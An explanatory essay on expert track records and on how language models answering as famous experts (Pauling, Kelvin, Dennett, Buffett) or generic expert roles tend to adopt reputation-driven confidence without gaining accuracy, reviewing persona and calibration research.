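Tetlock fixed most of the possible outcomes in advance, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil did not do this for the long list of predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In 2010 he graded 147 of them. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct because they would come true within a year or two, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He combined the first two groups to get a hit rate of 86 percent. Counting only the entirely correct predictions gives 78 percent, and adding the partially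 correct ones to his total gives 98 percent.

Outsiders graded Kurzweil's predictions much less generously. In 2013 the researcher Stuart Armstrong divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers, many from the online forum LessWrong, to grade them. About 42 percent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", including a little over a quarter of all verdicts that were "true". When he repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, about a quarter of the verdicts were favourable and more than half were "false".

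Kurzweil's score changes by up to 20 points depending on which of his own categories count as correct, but it changes more depending on who judges. Even his strictest figure is 36 points above the volunteers' total. Much of this gap comes from the wording of the predictions. For example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery such as watches and rings. A friendly grader could mark this correct because people clipped music players to their shirts, while an unfriendly one could mark it wrong for the lack of rings. Kurzweil also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check his calibration.

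It is harder to say whether 42 percent is a bad score. The quoted passage in *How accurate are the experts on TV?* cites a survey by the marketing scholar Steven Schnaars, in which about 80 percent of technology forecasts from around the 1970s were wrong. Kurzweil did better by either count, but he chose his own questions, and some were easy. For a useful comparison, other people would have had to answer the same questions in 1999.

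### Linus Pauling's hits and misses

There is usually no complete list of a scientist's claims. Linus Pauling, one of the most celebrated chemists of the twentieth century, made hundreds of claims over six decades, and nobody seems to have graded them all. His famous claims can still help test some common ideas about when to trust a great scientist.

Pauling won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for explaining the chemical bond and using it to work out the structure of complex substances. In 1951 he and his colleagues had proposed the alpha helix, a coil that is one of the basic shapes in proteins. Less than two years later, he and Robert Corey proposed a structure for DNA with three strands and with the phosphate groups packed together in the middle. The structure was wrong, and the mistake was in the chemistry, because under normal conditions those groups carry negative charges and would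 push one another apart. James Watson and Francis Crick published the correct double helix a couple of months later.

Pauling's record fits badly with the usual advice to trust experts inside their field and doubt them outside it. His DNA error was about molecular structure, his greatest strength. He also rejected quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an ordered pattern that never repeats. Dan Shechtman discovered them in 1982, but Pauling, who had trained as a crystallographer, insisted until his death in 1994 that they were ordinary crystals grown together. Shechtman won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2011. Yet one of Pauling's best results was in medicine, where he and his colleagues showed in 1949 that sickle cell anaemia comes from an abnormal form of haemoglobin.

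Pauling's later medical claims did much worse. From 1970 he promoted large doses of vitamin C against colds and then against cancer. Two trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit for patients with advanced cancer, although he disputed how the doctors had run them. Later reviews found that taking vitamin C regularly does not prevent colds in most people, though it shortens them slightly.

Pauling's age seems a somewhat better warning sign than his subject, since his claims about vitamin C and quasicrystals both date from the last 25 years of his life. But in his sixties he also helped develop the molecular clock, which dates evolutionary splits from differences between proteins and is still used by biologists in modified form. His willingness to trust a theory over awkward data may have contributed to both his successes and his failures. He was right to publish the alpha helix even though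 one measurement from X-ray images of natural fibres did not fit it, but he was wrong about quasicrystals when he trusted the old rules of crystallography over Shechtman's images. These episodes can't show how often he was right, because they are famous for being great successes or embarrassing failures.

### Whether superforecasters stayed good

Superforecasters, by contrast, became known through a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group put probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical questions. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers would lie between 10 and 90 percent. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. After the first year,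 the project named roughly the top 2 percent of its volunteers superforecasters.

The superforecasters' later scores show how much of their first-year success was luck. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports that they averaged 0.25 in the first year and the other volunteers 0.37, on the version of the Brier score that doubles every value. As a group, they increased their lead over the next two years. About 70 percent of superforecasters stayed in the top 2 percent from one year to the next. Across individual forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was about 0.65.

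That correlation shows considerable lasting skill, but it is too low to explain why so many stayed at the top. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would by itself keep only about a quarter of the top 2 percent in that group. The most likely explanation for the rest is that, after the first year, the project put superforecasters into teams with one another, where they shared information and criticised each other's reasoning. So their later scores reflect both their own skill and the benefit of working with other good forecasters.

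*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* reports that in a later tournament called Foretell, a team that included one of the article's contributors had a relative Brier score four times better than the team of designated top forecasters. Even skilled forecasters who earn that title in one competition may not outperform others in the next.

Still, a scored record is the best guide among those considered here. Even among Tetlock's original experts, those who did well on short-term questions also tended to do well on long-term questions and on questions outside their own fields. In the same study, experts who were more prominent in the media tended to be more overconfident. Scientific fame like Pauling's is good evidence of deep knowledge and at least one excellent idea, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a scientist's other claims are right, because scientists do not lose a Nobel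 Prize for later mistakes.

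## The persona a predictor builds from an expert's name

Language models have learned about Linus Pauling from some text he wrote, a lot of text other people wrote about him, and some remarks wrongly attributed to him. No model has learned from a complete record of his claims, because nobody has compiled one.

### Words by, about and falsely credited to an expert

An expert's own papers, lectures and interviews show the expert's way of arguing and favorite phrases. They also contain the expert's mistakes, stated as firmly as everything else because the expert did not know they were mistakes. Websites copy some of these words far more than others. A line from a television interview may appear on thousands of pages, while the qualification in a journal article appears on one.

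Profiles, obituaries and popular histories are more likely to mention an expert's correct predictions than the wrong ones. In an earlier example, this made a hit rate of 55 percent look like 83 percent. Such accounts also include praise, such as "the man who saw the crash coming".

The training text also includes false attributions. Many websites credit Albert Einstein with calling compound interest the eighth wonder of the world, though there is no good evidence that he said it. The training software does not check who said what, so a false quotation counts as much as a real one each time it appears.

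A model can also attach one expert's idea to another expert. In *InvestPhilBench*, Chen and Qu (2026) give the example of "margin of safety", a phrase used by both Benjamin Graham and Warren Buffett, the investors. For Graham it meant buying shares at less than two thirds of the company's net asset value. For Buffett it meant paying clearly less than a conservative estimate of what the business is worth, based on the cash it will produce for its owners. A model that has mostly learned that great investors want a margin of safety may answer a question about Graham with Buffett's calculation. Chen and Qu also found that different models gave the same wrong year, 1990 instead of 1986, for when Buffett introduced the term "owner earnings". They attribute the error to 1990 appearing near the phrase more often in the training text.

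### How a model could turn this text into a speaker

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a role. The prompt outlines a character, and the model continues the text as someone who fits that outline might. It can draw on all the characters in its training text, including those in novels, biographies, interview transcripts and newspaper articles.

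Unlike an actor, who usually studies one part in advance, a model does not settle on a single character. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a performer in improvised theatre and illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object has not chosen one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the user asks it to reveal the object several times from the same point, it may name different objects. Similarly, "answer as Warren Buffett" fits the writer of the shareholder letters, the folksy billionaire of magazine profiles and the hero of a stock-picking blog. Each sentence of the reply rules out some of these. If the first sentence is bold, the rest will probably match it.

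According to Shanahan and colleagues, details a model makes up tend to change when the user regenerates the reply, while falsehoods it has learned as facts stay much the same. A user could therefore run the same prompt ten times and distrust whatever changes. But a famous misquotation would probably keep appearing, since the model has learned it as a fact about the expert.

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest how a model could connect certain speakers with the truth, which role play does not explain. They propose that truthful sources resemble one another, for example in their formal style and in the facts they agree on, so a model can learn to treat them as a group, which they call a persona. They tested this with Alpaca, an early chatbot, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Further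 training on correct answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to other, unrelated questions from 39 to 74 percent, while training on false answers lowered it to 10 percent. Since the training answers contained no facts that would help with the test questions, the researchers conclude that the training moved the model towards a truthful or an untruthful group of speakers.

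That conclusion may be too strong. The researchers acknowledge that TruthfulQA has patterns a model can exploit, such as "no" often being the right answer. On a different set of misconceptions, training on correct answers raised truthfulness only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers did carry over, lowering truthfulness to 31 percent.

Joshi and colleagues had more control when they trained a small model from scratch on arithmetic equations from invented speakers. Each symbol had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. Some speakers nearly always used the true meanings, and others the false ones. The researchers left out all equations in which certain speakers used one of the symbols, then tested the model on those equations. If the training data contained a clear group of truthful speakers, the model predicted that a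 speaker who was truthful about the other symbols would be truthful about this one too. Without such a group, it gave false answers even for the most truthful speaker, because the most similar speaker in the data was wrong about that symbol.

The researchers also examined this model's internal numbers just before it gave an answer. From these, a simple classifier could recover the true answer 92 to 100 percent of the time and the false answer 79 to 96 percent of the time, whether or not the speaker was truthful. Classifiers trained to find the answer to an unrelated operation were right less than half the time. The model apparently computed both answers and then produced the one that fit the speaker. Larger models may work differently, since they have to identify a speaker from ordinary text, while this one was given an explicit label.

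The most recent account is *The Persona Selection Model* by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots. They argue that a model learns many personas from its training text, including those of real people, because it has to predict what they say. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, for instance, it needs some model of Obama. Further training then refines one character, the helpful assistant. The researchers are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour this explains.

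Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", without giving it any examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Because descriptions of a character can change how a model plays that character, a persona with a famous investor's name may well sound fearless if thousands of pages describe the investor that way.

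But the model could already write German. It can also write fearless prose, though it can't learn what interest rates will do next year by reading that somebody is always right about them. Marks and colleagues make a related point about authors. An author who believes that water boils at 50°C may have a character say so, and cannot write a character who knows the correct temperature.

### An argument from reputation to overconfidence

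These accounts suggest an argument about what happens when somebody asks a text predictor for a famous expert's answer. It has the following premises:

1. The model produces the kind of text that would follow the expert's name in its training data.
2. That text favours the expert's successes and firm statements over their failures and doubts.
3. The name gives the model no knowledge that it lacked before.

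If these premises are true, the persona will speak with the confidence that the expert's reputation suggests but will be only as accurate as the model itself. Each premise is open to objections, some of which are good.

Further training may override the persona. When a chatbot plays an investor, the speaker may still be the helpful assistant, imitating the investor. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar possibility, in which one persona plays another and may distort it for its own reasons. For example, an assistant trained to add caveats could keep telling people to consult a financial adviser while playing Warren Buffett.

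It is hard to say how often this happens. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to being the assistant. Pushing the activity away from that direction seemed to make models "forget" that they were AI systems, and some conversations, such as emotional ones, caused a similar drift on their own. So the assistant's habits may weaken when a model plays somebody else. Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to models without further training and say the effect of such training is unclear.

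If the assistant keeps its usual habits when it plays the expert, the persona won't necessarily sound as confident as the expert's reputation suggests, but it still doesn't gain the expert's accuracy. At best, the user gets the chatbot's usual judgment and level of confidence, expressed in the expert's vocabulary.

I think the most interesting objection is that a good predictor might correct for the expert's reputation. If Hubinger and colleagues are right that a model also represents how text gets onto the internet, it could learn that profiles of investors leave out most of the losses, and allow for this when it predicts what a particular investor would say. And if a prompt looks like the start of an interview, the model has to predict the investor's own words, so it would use the flattering profiles only as evidence about the person.

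However, the model can correct only for what left some trace in its training data, since, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, information that could not enter the data cannot be extracted from the model. The model could discount flattery in general, but it would apply the same discount to a lucky investor and a skilled one if later texts left out the misses of both. A model that did infer the real person would also reproduce that person's confidence. In Tetlock's study, experts in general were overconfident, and those most in demand were more so. Better prediction could therefore replace the exaggerations in an expert's reputation with the expert's own overconfidence.

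Some experts, such as forecasters who give exact odds and revise them often, are known for caution. Their names should produce a hedging persona, so the claim that an expert's name leads to firm statements is false for them. This persona might help a model that is normally overconfident, but it would harm one that is not. If a model's answers are right 75 percent of the time and a cautious persona gives them all 60 percent, the average Brier score is 0.21, compared with about 0.19 for saying 75 percent (lower is better). The model's accuracy also varies between subjects, so caution that suits its answers about wars may be far too much for its answers about chemistry.

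**A name can change which knowledge the model uses.** Joshi and colleagues' small model held both a true answer and a false one, and which it gave depended on the speaker's label. A physicist's name could similarly lead a chatbot to give the textbook answer instead of a popular misconception. That would make its answers more accurate even though the name added no new facts, so "the model's own accuracy" is a range that depends on the prompt.

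This effect should be much weaker for predictions. The model may have stored both the correct and the wrong answer to an exam question, but it can't have stored the result of an election that hasn't happened. A name could still steer it towards a better way of reasoning about the election, such as checking how often incumbents win. So the third premise is true as stated, but it doesn't show that a name is useless.

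The argument as a whole seems plausible when the expert is bold and celebrated and the model has had little further training. For current chatbots, it gives a reason to expect overconfidence but no estimate of how much.

### What inherited confidence costs

Suppose a persona states 83 percent confidence in every answer, as the expert's reputation suggests, and 55 percent of its answers are right. By the formula for the Brier score given earlier, the average is

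$$0.55 \times 0.45 + (0.83 - 0.55)^2 = 0.2475 + 0.0784 \approx 0.326.$$

The same answers with a stated confidence of 55 percent would score about 0.248. Even if the user ignored the persona's probabilities and always said 50 percent, the score would be 0.25, which is better than the persona's 0.326. Nearly all of the 0.326 comes from the wrong answers, each of which scores 0.83² ≈ 0.69.

A little overconfidence is enough to make a persona's stated probabilities score worse than a constant 50 percent. For a hit rate *h* above one half, answers with a stated probability *p* beat a constant 50 percent only if *p* is between 0.5 and 2*h* − 0.5. When *h* is 0.55, the upper limit is 60 percent. A persona that always says 83 percent has to be right more than 66.5 percent of the time to beat a constant 50 percent.

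These numbers assume that the persona is equally sure of everything. Real experts vary their confidence, and a persona that said 83 percent mainly when it was likely to be right would score better. The score also measures only the stated probabilities, so the overconfidence doesn't hurt someone who wants a yes or no and ignores them. But few people who ask a celebrated investor for advice ignore how sure he sounds.

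### Asking Pauling about vitamin C

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to answer as Linus Pauling and say whether daily vitamin C prevents colds. The chatbot has probably learned both Pauling's firm claims that it helps and the later reviews that contradict them.

A faithful Pauling persona would say yes and be wrong. If it gave the claim a probability of 95 percent, its Brier score would be 0.90, while the same chatbot answering as itself might give 5 percent and score 0.0025. A persona that said no would be correct, but Pauling never conceded the point, so the user would be reading the chatbot's own answer under his name.

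Here the user can easily discover the mistake, because it is famous. The risk is greater when Pauling's view on a question is obscure or he never wrote about it. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic model treated a speaker who was truthful on some topics as truthful on another. A chatbot that did the same with Pauling might repeat whatever he would have claimed about a new diet as confidently as it explains chemical bonds. It might also associate his name so strongly with vitamins that its answers about chemistry get worse.

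### Asking Kelvin in 1900 about the age of the Earth

The physicist William Thomson, Lord Kelvin, calculated how long the Earth would have taken to cool from a molten state to its present temperature. In 1897 he estimated 20 to 40 million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than a hundred times his upper limit. He assumed that heat moved through the interior only by conduction, but the engineer John Perry had pointed out in 1895 that a partly fluid interior would allow a much older Earth.

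Suppose the prompt asks for Kelvin's answer in 1900 on the age of the Earth. Shanahan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup says that France are the champions. They describe this as playing a knowledgeable person from 2018. That chatbot had no newer information, but the one playing Kelvin has almost certainly learned the correct age. It must leave this out to play him well, so a more faithful persona is less accurate.

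Keeping everything learned since 1900 out of the persona's answers may be difficult. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use old-fashioned names for birds and then said that the United States had 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. So a model can shift a surprising number of its answers to another period, but the shift may be incomplete, and a user would have trouble noticing. In 1862, Kelvin qualified a related calculation about the Sun by allowing for unknown sources of heat. Popular accounts usually drop the qualification and make him sound more certain than he was. If the persona said "20 to 40 million years, unless the Earth has some source of heat we do not know of", the caveat might look like later knowledge of radioactivity, but it could come from Kelvin himself.

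A prompt that asks for Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age without giving a date leaves open whether he knows about radioactivity. A persona with modern textbook knowledge would presumably answer 4.5 billion years, but then Kelvin's name adds nothing except perhaps his tone. Many users would like Kelvin's way of thinking combined with modern evidence, though nobody can check that answer against the real Kelvin, who died in 1907.

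### The model trained on Daniel Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) compared a model with a living expert, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who has since died. They further trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on most of his philosophical writing (15 books and 269 articles). They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions. The model answered each question four times, and the researchers used its answers without picking the best. Participants saw the five answers to each question and tried to identify Dennett's.

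*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* reports that twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer from the model's answers 51 percent of the time. The researchers had expected 80 percent, and guessing would have given 20. The experts would score 51 percent if they recognised Dennett's answer about 39 percent of the time and guessed otherwise. Readers of philosophy blogs scored 48 percent, and ordinary participants were close to chance. On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the model's answers than chose Dennett's own.

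One of those questions was whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. Dennett answered that today's smart machines have no beliefs, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. The model answered that some robots may already have them, and mentioned the work of Rodney Brooks at MIT. Eleven experts picked the model's answer, and five picked Dennett's.

In *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that the experts had good reasons. For most of his career, Dennett was famous for the view that a thing has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is an effective way to predict its behaviour. He applied this even to chess computers, and in those years he often mentioned Brooks's robots. He grew much more sceptical about AI towards the end of his life, but his late writing was a small part of the total, so the model in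 effect gave the average of his views over his career rather than his final view.

A persona can lag behind an expert's current views even when it is built almost entirely from the expert's own words. This is a serious weakness in forecasting, where much of the skill is in revising old opinions. One of Schwitzgebel's readers suggested giving recent writing more weight. Schwitzgebel thinks this should be possible, but warns that relying too heavily on a small amount of text can make the results strange or unstable.

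He also describes a trade-off between fidelity and novelty, which his student Bhavya Sharma pointed out. A perfectly faithful replica could only quote, much as Rebind's chatbot passes on John Kaag's recorded remarks. A replica that answers new questions has to go beyond the texts, and the further it goes, the more it risks becoming generic.

The Dennett experiment is good evidence that a model can imitate an expert's opinions closely enough to fool specialists fairly often. Schwitzgebel thinks the model captured the content of Dennett's views better than the wit of his prose. But specialists can judge an answer only by what they know of Dennett, so they are partly judging whether it sounds like him, and on the robot question they favored an answer that fit his reputation over the one he gave. Philosophy has no answer key, so the results cannot show whether the model reasoned as well as Dennett.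 A chatbot given only his name in a prompt lacks this model's special training on his books, so it may do worse, although newer models are far more capable than GPT-3.

### Buffett's phrases and Buffett's procedure

An investor's method is easier to check, at least when the investor has written it down. Chen and Qu built *InvestPhilBench* from the published writing of nine famous investors, including Buffett, Graham and George Soros. Its 243 questions range from recognising a principle to applying an investor's whole procedure to an invented company. The benchmark sets out 25 of these procedures step by step.

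Buffett's checklist for buying a company has six steps, and failing any of them ends the analysis. The first asks whether he understands the business. Chen and Qu report that Buffett has said he doesn't understand pharmaceutical companies, so a model that applies his checklist to one should reject it immediately. If the model goes on to discuss the company's share price and profits, it isn't following the checklist, even if it sounds like Buffett.

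Chen and Qu scored the answers in two ways. The composite score combines several automatic measures, including whether an answer mentions the right concepts and sounds like the right investor. The step score checks each step of the procedure separately. When models had to reconstruct a procedure from memory, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a composite score of 0.932 out of 1, but the leading models' step scores were only about 0.77. When they had to apply a procedure to a new case, step scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Chen and Qu conclude that the composite score rewards fluent prose and hides mistakes in the procedure.

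If 0.77 were the chance of getting each step right, and mistakes were independent, a model would get all six steps of Buffett's checklist right only about 21 percent of the time. The real figure is likely to be higher, because mistakes probably cluster in the harder procedures, but a model with a high average can still get at least one step wrong in many checklists.

The results are preliminary, as Chen and Qu say. They compared only four models and did not use the same judge for all the scores, which they describe as confounded upper bounds. On 100 answers that experts had also rated, the composite correlated at 0.72 with the experts' ratings. No investment professionals have taken the test, so nobody knows whether 0.77 is a poor score. The gap between the two scores is still informative because it is in the direction we would expect if models learn an investor's phrases more thoroughly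 than the procedure behind them.

The test also covers contradictions. Buffett called airlines "the worst sort of business", bought $7.7 billion of airline shares in 2016 and sold them at a loss in 2020. An answer that gives only his warnings against airlines gets no marks. Chen and Qu suspect that models leave out such contradictions because the training text preserves idealised versions of famous investors, but they have not tested this.

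The first step on the checklist, turning down any business the investor doesn't understand, matters for accuracy as well as fidelity. An investor who does this earns his record on the few businesses that remain, so a persona that gives a confident opinion on any company the user names is answering a much harder set of questions. Even following the checklist perfectly would not guarantee good investments, and a simulated Warren Buffett could pick winning shares for reasons that have nothing to do with Buffett.

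## Accuracy and stated confidence when a model answers exam questions as an expert

Most tests of expert personas give the model an unnamed role, such as "You are a mathematician", instead of a famous name. Researchers usually run these tests on exam questions. The results can show whether telling the model it is an expert makes its answers more accurate or only more confident, but they can't show the effect of a famous name such as "Albert Einstein".

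### Early claims that expert roles raise scores

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) suggested that giving a model a role could make it much better at reasoning. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, on twelve sets of problems. For arithmetic, they told the model that it was an excellent maths teacher who always taught students correctly. They collected several replies to this instruction, picked the one that best fitted the role, and put the instruction and that reply before every problem. Accuracy rose from 53.5 to 63.8 percent on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and from 23.8 to 84.2 percent on a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several names.

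The researchers think the role worked by getting the model to reason step by step. In one example, a boy 4 feet tall grows 3 inches. Without a role, the model added the two numbers and got 7 inches. When given the role of a teacher, it converted the 4 feet to inches before adding.

Some of the other roles had nothing to do with expertise. For a puzzle about coin flips, the researchers told the model that it was the coin, and accuracy rose from 55.2 to 89.4 percent. A coin has no knowledge to imitate, so the gain must have come from something else in the prompt. The plain instruction "Let's think step by step" did better on that puzzle, at 98.8 percent, but hardly helped on AQuA.

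Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, had GPT-3.5 write a detailed description of an ideal expert for each request. For a question about the structure of an atom, this was a physicist with a deep understanding of subatomic particles. GPT-4 then compared 500 pairs of answers and preferred the expert's answer 48.5 percent of the time and the ordinary answer 23 percent of the time. It may have preferred the expert answers partly because they looked more thorough, since they averaged 138 words and the ordinary answers 108. The researchers did not measure how often either kind was correct.

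Most of the advantage disappeared when other researchers measured accuracy. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports an average gain of only 1 percent from the same technique. The paper calls this improvement significant, but its p-value is 0.21, so a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five even if the technique had no effect.

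### Later tests with more roles and models

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to physics. The roles included 112 occupations, and most of the others were relationships such as mother or friend. Across four families of open models, no role significantly improved accuracy compared with giving no role, and some lowered it. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than those that didn't. Telling the model that it was talking to someone in a role, such as a lawyer, worked slightly better than telling it that it had that role.

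Picking the best role for each question after seeing the results would have raised accuracy considerably. But when the researchers tried to pick the role in advance, their methods often did no better than choosing at random. If 162 roles answer a question with four options, one of them will often be correct by chance, like the lucky forecasters who got nine out of ten predictions right. Knowing which role was correct is therefore little help in choosing one for the next question.

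Other studies had mixed results. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) concludes that expert personas can help in their own field but lower performance overall. In *Principled Personas* (2025), expert personas usually helped or made no difference, while irrelevant details such as a name often lowered scores. The names were ones like "Alexander", which don't suggest any expertise, so a name like Einstein's could have a different effect.

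The newest of these studies found more benefit from expert roles. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested 20 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with eight roles that included mathematician, physicist and engineer. On AQuA, a role raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 72.4 to 80.3 percent and GPT-4.1's from 80.3 to 82.7 percent. On easier, school-level maths problems, both models did slightly worse with a role.

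The largest gains may have little to do with expertise. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 20.9 percent on AQuA without a role and 67.3 percent with one. The lower score is about what random guessing would give on AQuA's five-option questions, yet the model solved 86 percent of the school-level problems without a role. Khan and colleagues used software to find the answer in each reply, and a reply counted as wrong if the software found none. So the role may mainly have led Gemma to write its answers in a form the software could read.

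They also chose the roles in a way that favours good results. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, they tried all eight roles on a smaller model and kept the best one for each test. When GPT-4.1 chose its own role, its AQuA score was 68.5 percent, almost 12 points lower than with no role. An expert role can help some models on some tests, but a user would have trouble knowing in advance which role to choose.

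### Why a persona might make recall worse

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed. In their main results, the model scored 71.6 percent on MMLU without a persona, 68.0 percent with a short label such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3 percent with a full paragraph about the expert's skills.

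The same personas improved some written answers. On MT-Bench, a test in which another model marks replies out of ten, long expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and engineering. Scores for writing also rose, but scores fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for maths. Each category has only ten questions, so the smallest differences mean very little.

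Hu and colleagues suggest that the two results come from different stages of training. A model acquires most of its factual knowledge in its basic training, and in further training it learns to adopt a tone and keep to a format. An expert persona draws on the skills from further training, which can improve a professional email but may interfere with recalling a fact. In one example, a model was asked for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it wrote that nine outcomes add up to less than 3, when there is only one.

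This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from exam scores. On MMLU, the researchers took the model's answer to be whichever letter from A to D it gave the highest probability. The model wrote no reasoning before answering, so a persona could not help by encouraging step-by-step reasoning, as it apparently did for GPT-3.5.

The loss also varied greatly between models. With long personas, Mistral 7B fell only from 59.8 to 58.4 percent, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68.4 to 46.3 percent. In social science, Llama's score fell from 77.3 to 21.8 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Missing knowledge alone would not push the score that low, so the prompt probably disrupted how the model selected an answer letter. The social science prompt also used a "helpful assistant" persona in place of a missing expert. In science and engineering, where Llama was given an expert persona,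 its score still fell from 58.9 to 45.1 percent.

In two models with extra training on worked reasoning, nearly any persona improved MT-Bench scores for reasoning, coding and science. As with the talking coin, the benefit did not depend on the persona's expertise. Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the longer prompt, which seems to have encouraged the kind of reasoning these models had practised.

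The researchers then built PRISM, a method that trains a model to use personas only where they help. The model writes practice requests and answers each one with and without an expert persona. It compares the two answers in both orders, and the persona's answer has to win both times. A small add-on to the model learns to produce these winning answers without the persona in the prompt, and a switch learns when to activate the add-on. With PRISM, Qwen 2.5 7B kept its MMLU score of 71.7 percent, and its MT-Bench average rose from 7.56 to 7.76. The switch activated the add-on for only about 6 percent of MMLU questions.

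All the models in that comparison were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not measure confidence. Still, the results suggest that with small models it is sensible to use an expert persona for style but not when asking for facts.

### Models are overconfident without a persona

A model may already be overconfident before it is asked to answer as an expert. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five models yes/no questions generated by a program, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. All five overestimated their accuracy, by about 20 percentage points for OpenAI's o1 and about 60 for GPT-3.5. The models stated very similar confidence despite differing in accuracy. People who answered a sample of the same questions were right 66 percent of the time and thought they were right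 70 percent of the time.

Sun and colleagues also let people revise their answers after seeing a model's answers. This made people 5.6 to 7 percentage points more accurate but raised their confidence even more. Their overconfidence, which had been about 4 points, grew by 4.2 points if they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 if they also saw how confident the model was. Seeing the model's confidence did not make them significantly more accurate than seeing its answer alone. A persona that states higher confidence without being right more often could therefore mislead users even when its answers are useful.

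How overconfident a model appears also depends on how it expresses its confidence. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave the small model Qwen3-4B short stories, such as one about a pencil in one of three boxes. If the story rules out only one box, nobody can know which of the other two holds the pencil. On such questions, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14 percent of the time when it answered in words, and wrongly gave a definite answer 27 percent of the time when it could say "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave the top rating 80 percent of the time.

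The researchers then identified 20 features of the model's internal activity that helped it express uncertainty. Strengthening these features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers given in words, but only 1 of 241 overconfident numerical ratings. In this model, at least, numerical ratings were the least reliable measure of confidence, although calibration experiments generally need them.

### Confidence in an expert and in a layman

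Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested whether a persona changes a model's accuracy, its confidence or both. They gave three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) physics, chemistry and biology questions at three levels. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the hardest came from GPQA, a set written by people who had a doctorate or were working towards one.

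The models answered exam questions in batches of ten as an expert in the subject, as a layman and as a randomly chosen person. In response to a separate prompt, they estimated how many of the ten questions such a person would get right. All three models gave higher estimates for the expert and lower ones for the layman, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

The researchers summarise this with an overplacement score. In psychology, overplacement means rating somebody's performance too highly compared with other people's. If *C* is the estimated share of correct answers and *A* is the actual share, the score is

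$$(C_{\text{persona}} - A_{\text{persona}}) - (C_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{self}}).$$

Suppose a model with no persona predicts that it will get six of ten questions right and gets five, so it overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points. It predicts that an expert will get nine right, but gets five again when it answers as one. Subtracting the first overestimate from this one gives an overplacement score of 40 − 10 = 30. If it predicts that a layman will get three right and still gets five when it answers as one, the score is −20 − 10 = −30.

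When accuracy is the same with and without the persona, the two *A* terms cancel and the score is the difference between the two estimates. A positive score therefore does not always mean that the persona is overconfident. If a model underestimated its own score by 20 points and estimated the expert's score correctly, the overplacement score would be 20.

The three models had positive scores for experts and negative scores for laymen. For a randomly chosen person, GPT-4o and Llama had negative scores, while Claude's was close to zero. These results fit two parts of the earlier argument about famous names, that a persona can raise confidence and that it doesn't add knowledge.

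**The wording of the confidence question weakens this evidence.** The researchers told the model "You are" an expert when they wanted answers, but for the estimate they described an expert called A and asked how many questions A could answer. The model may have been right that a real physicist would do better than a layman. It would be mistaken only if it meant this as a prediction of its own score when playing the physicist. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model, answering as an expert, would state such high confidence in its own answers.

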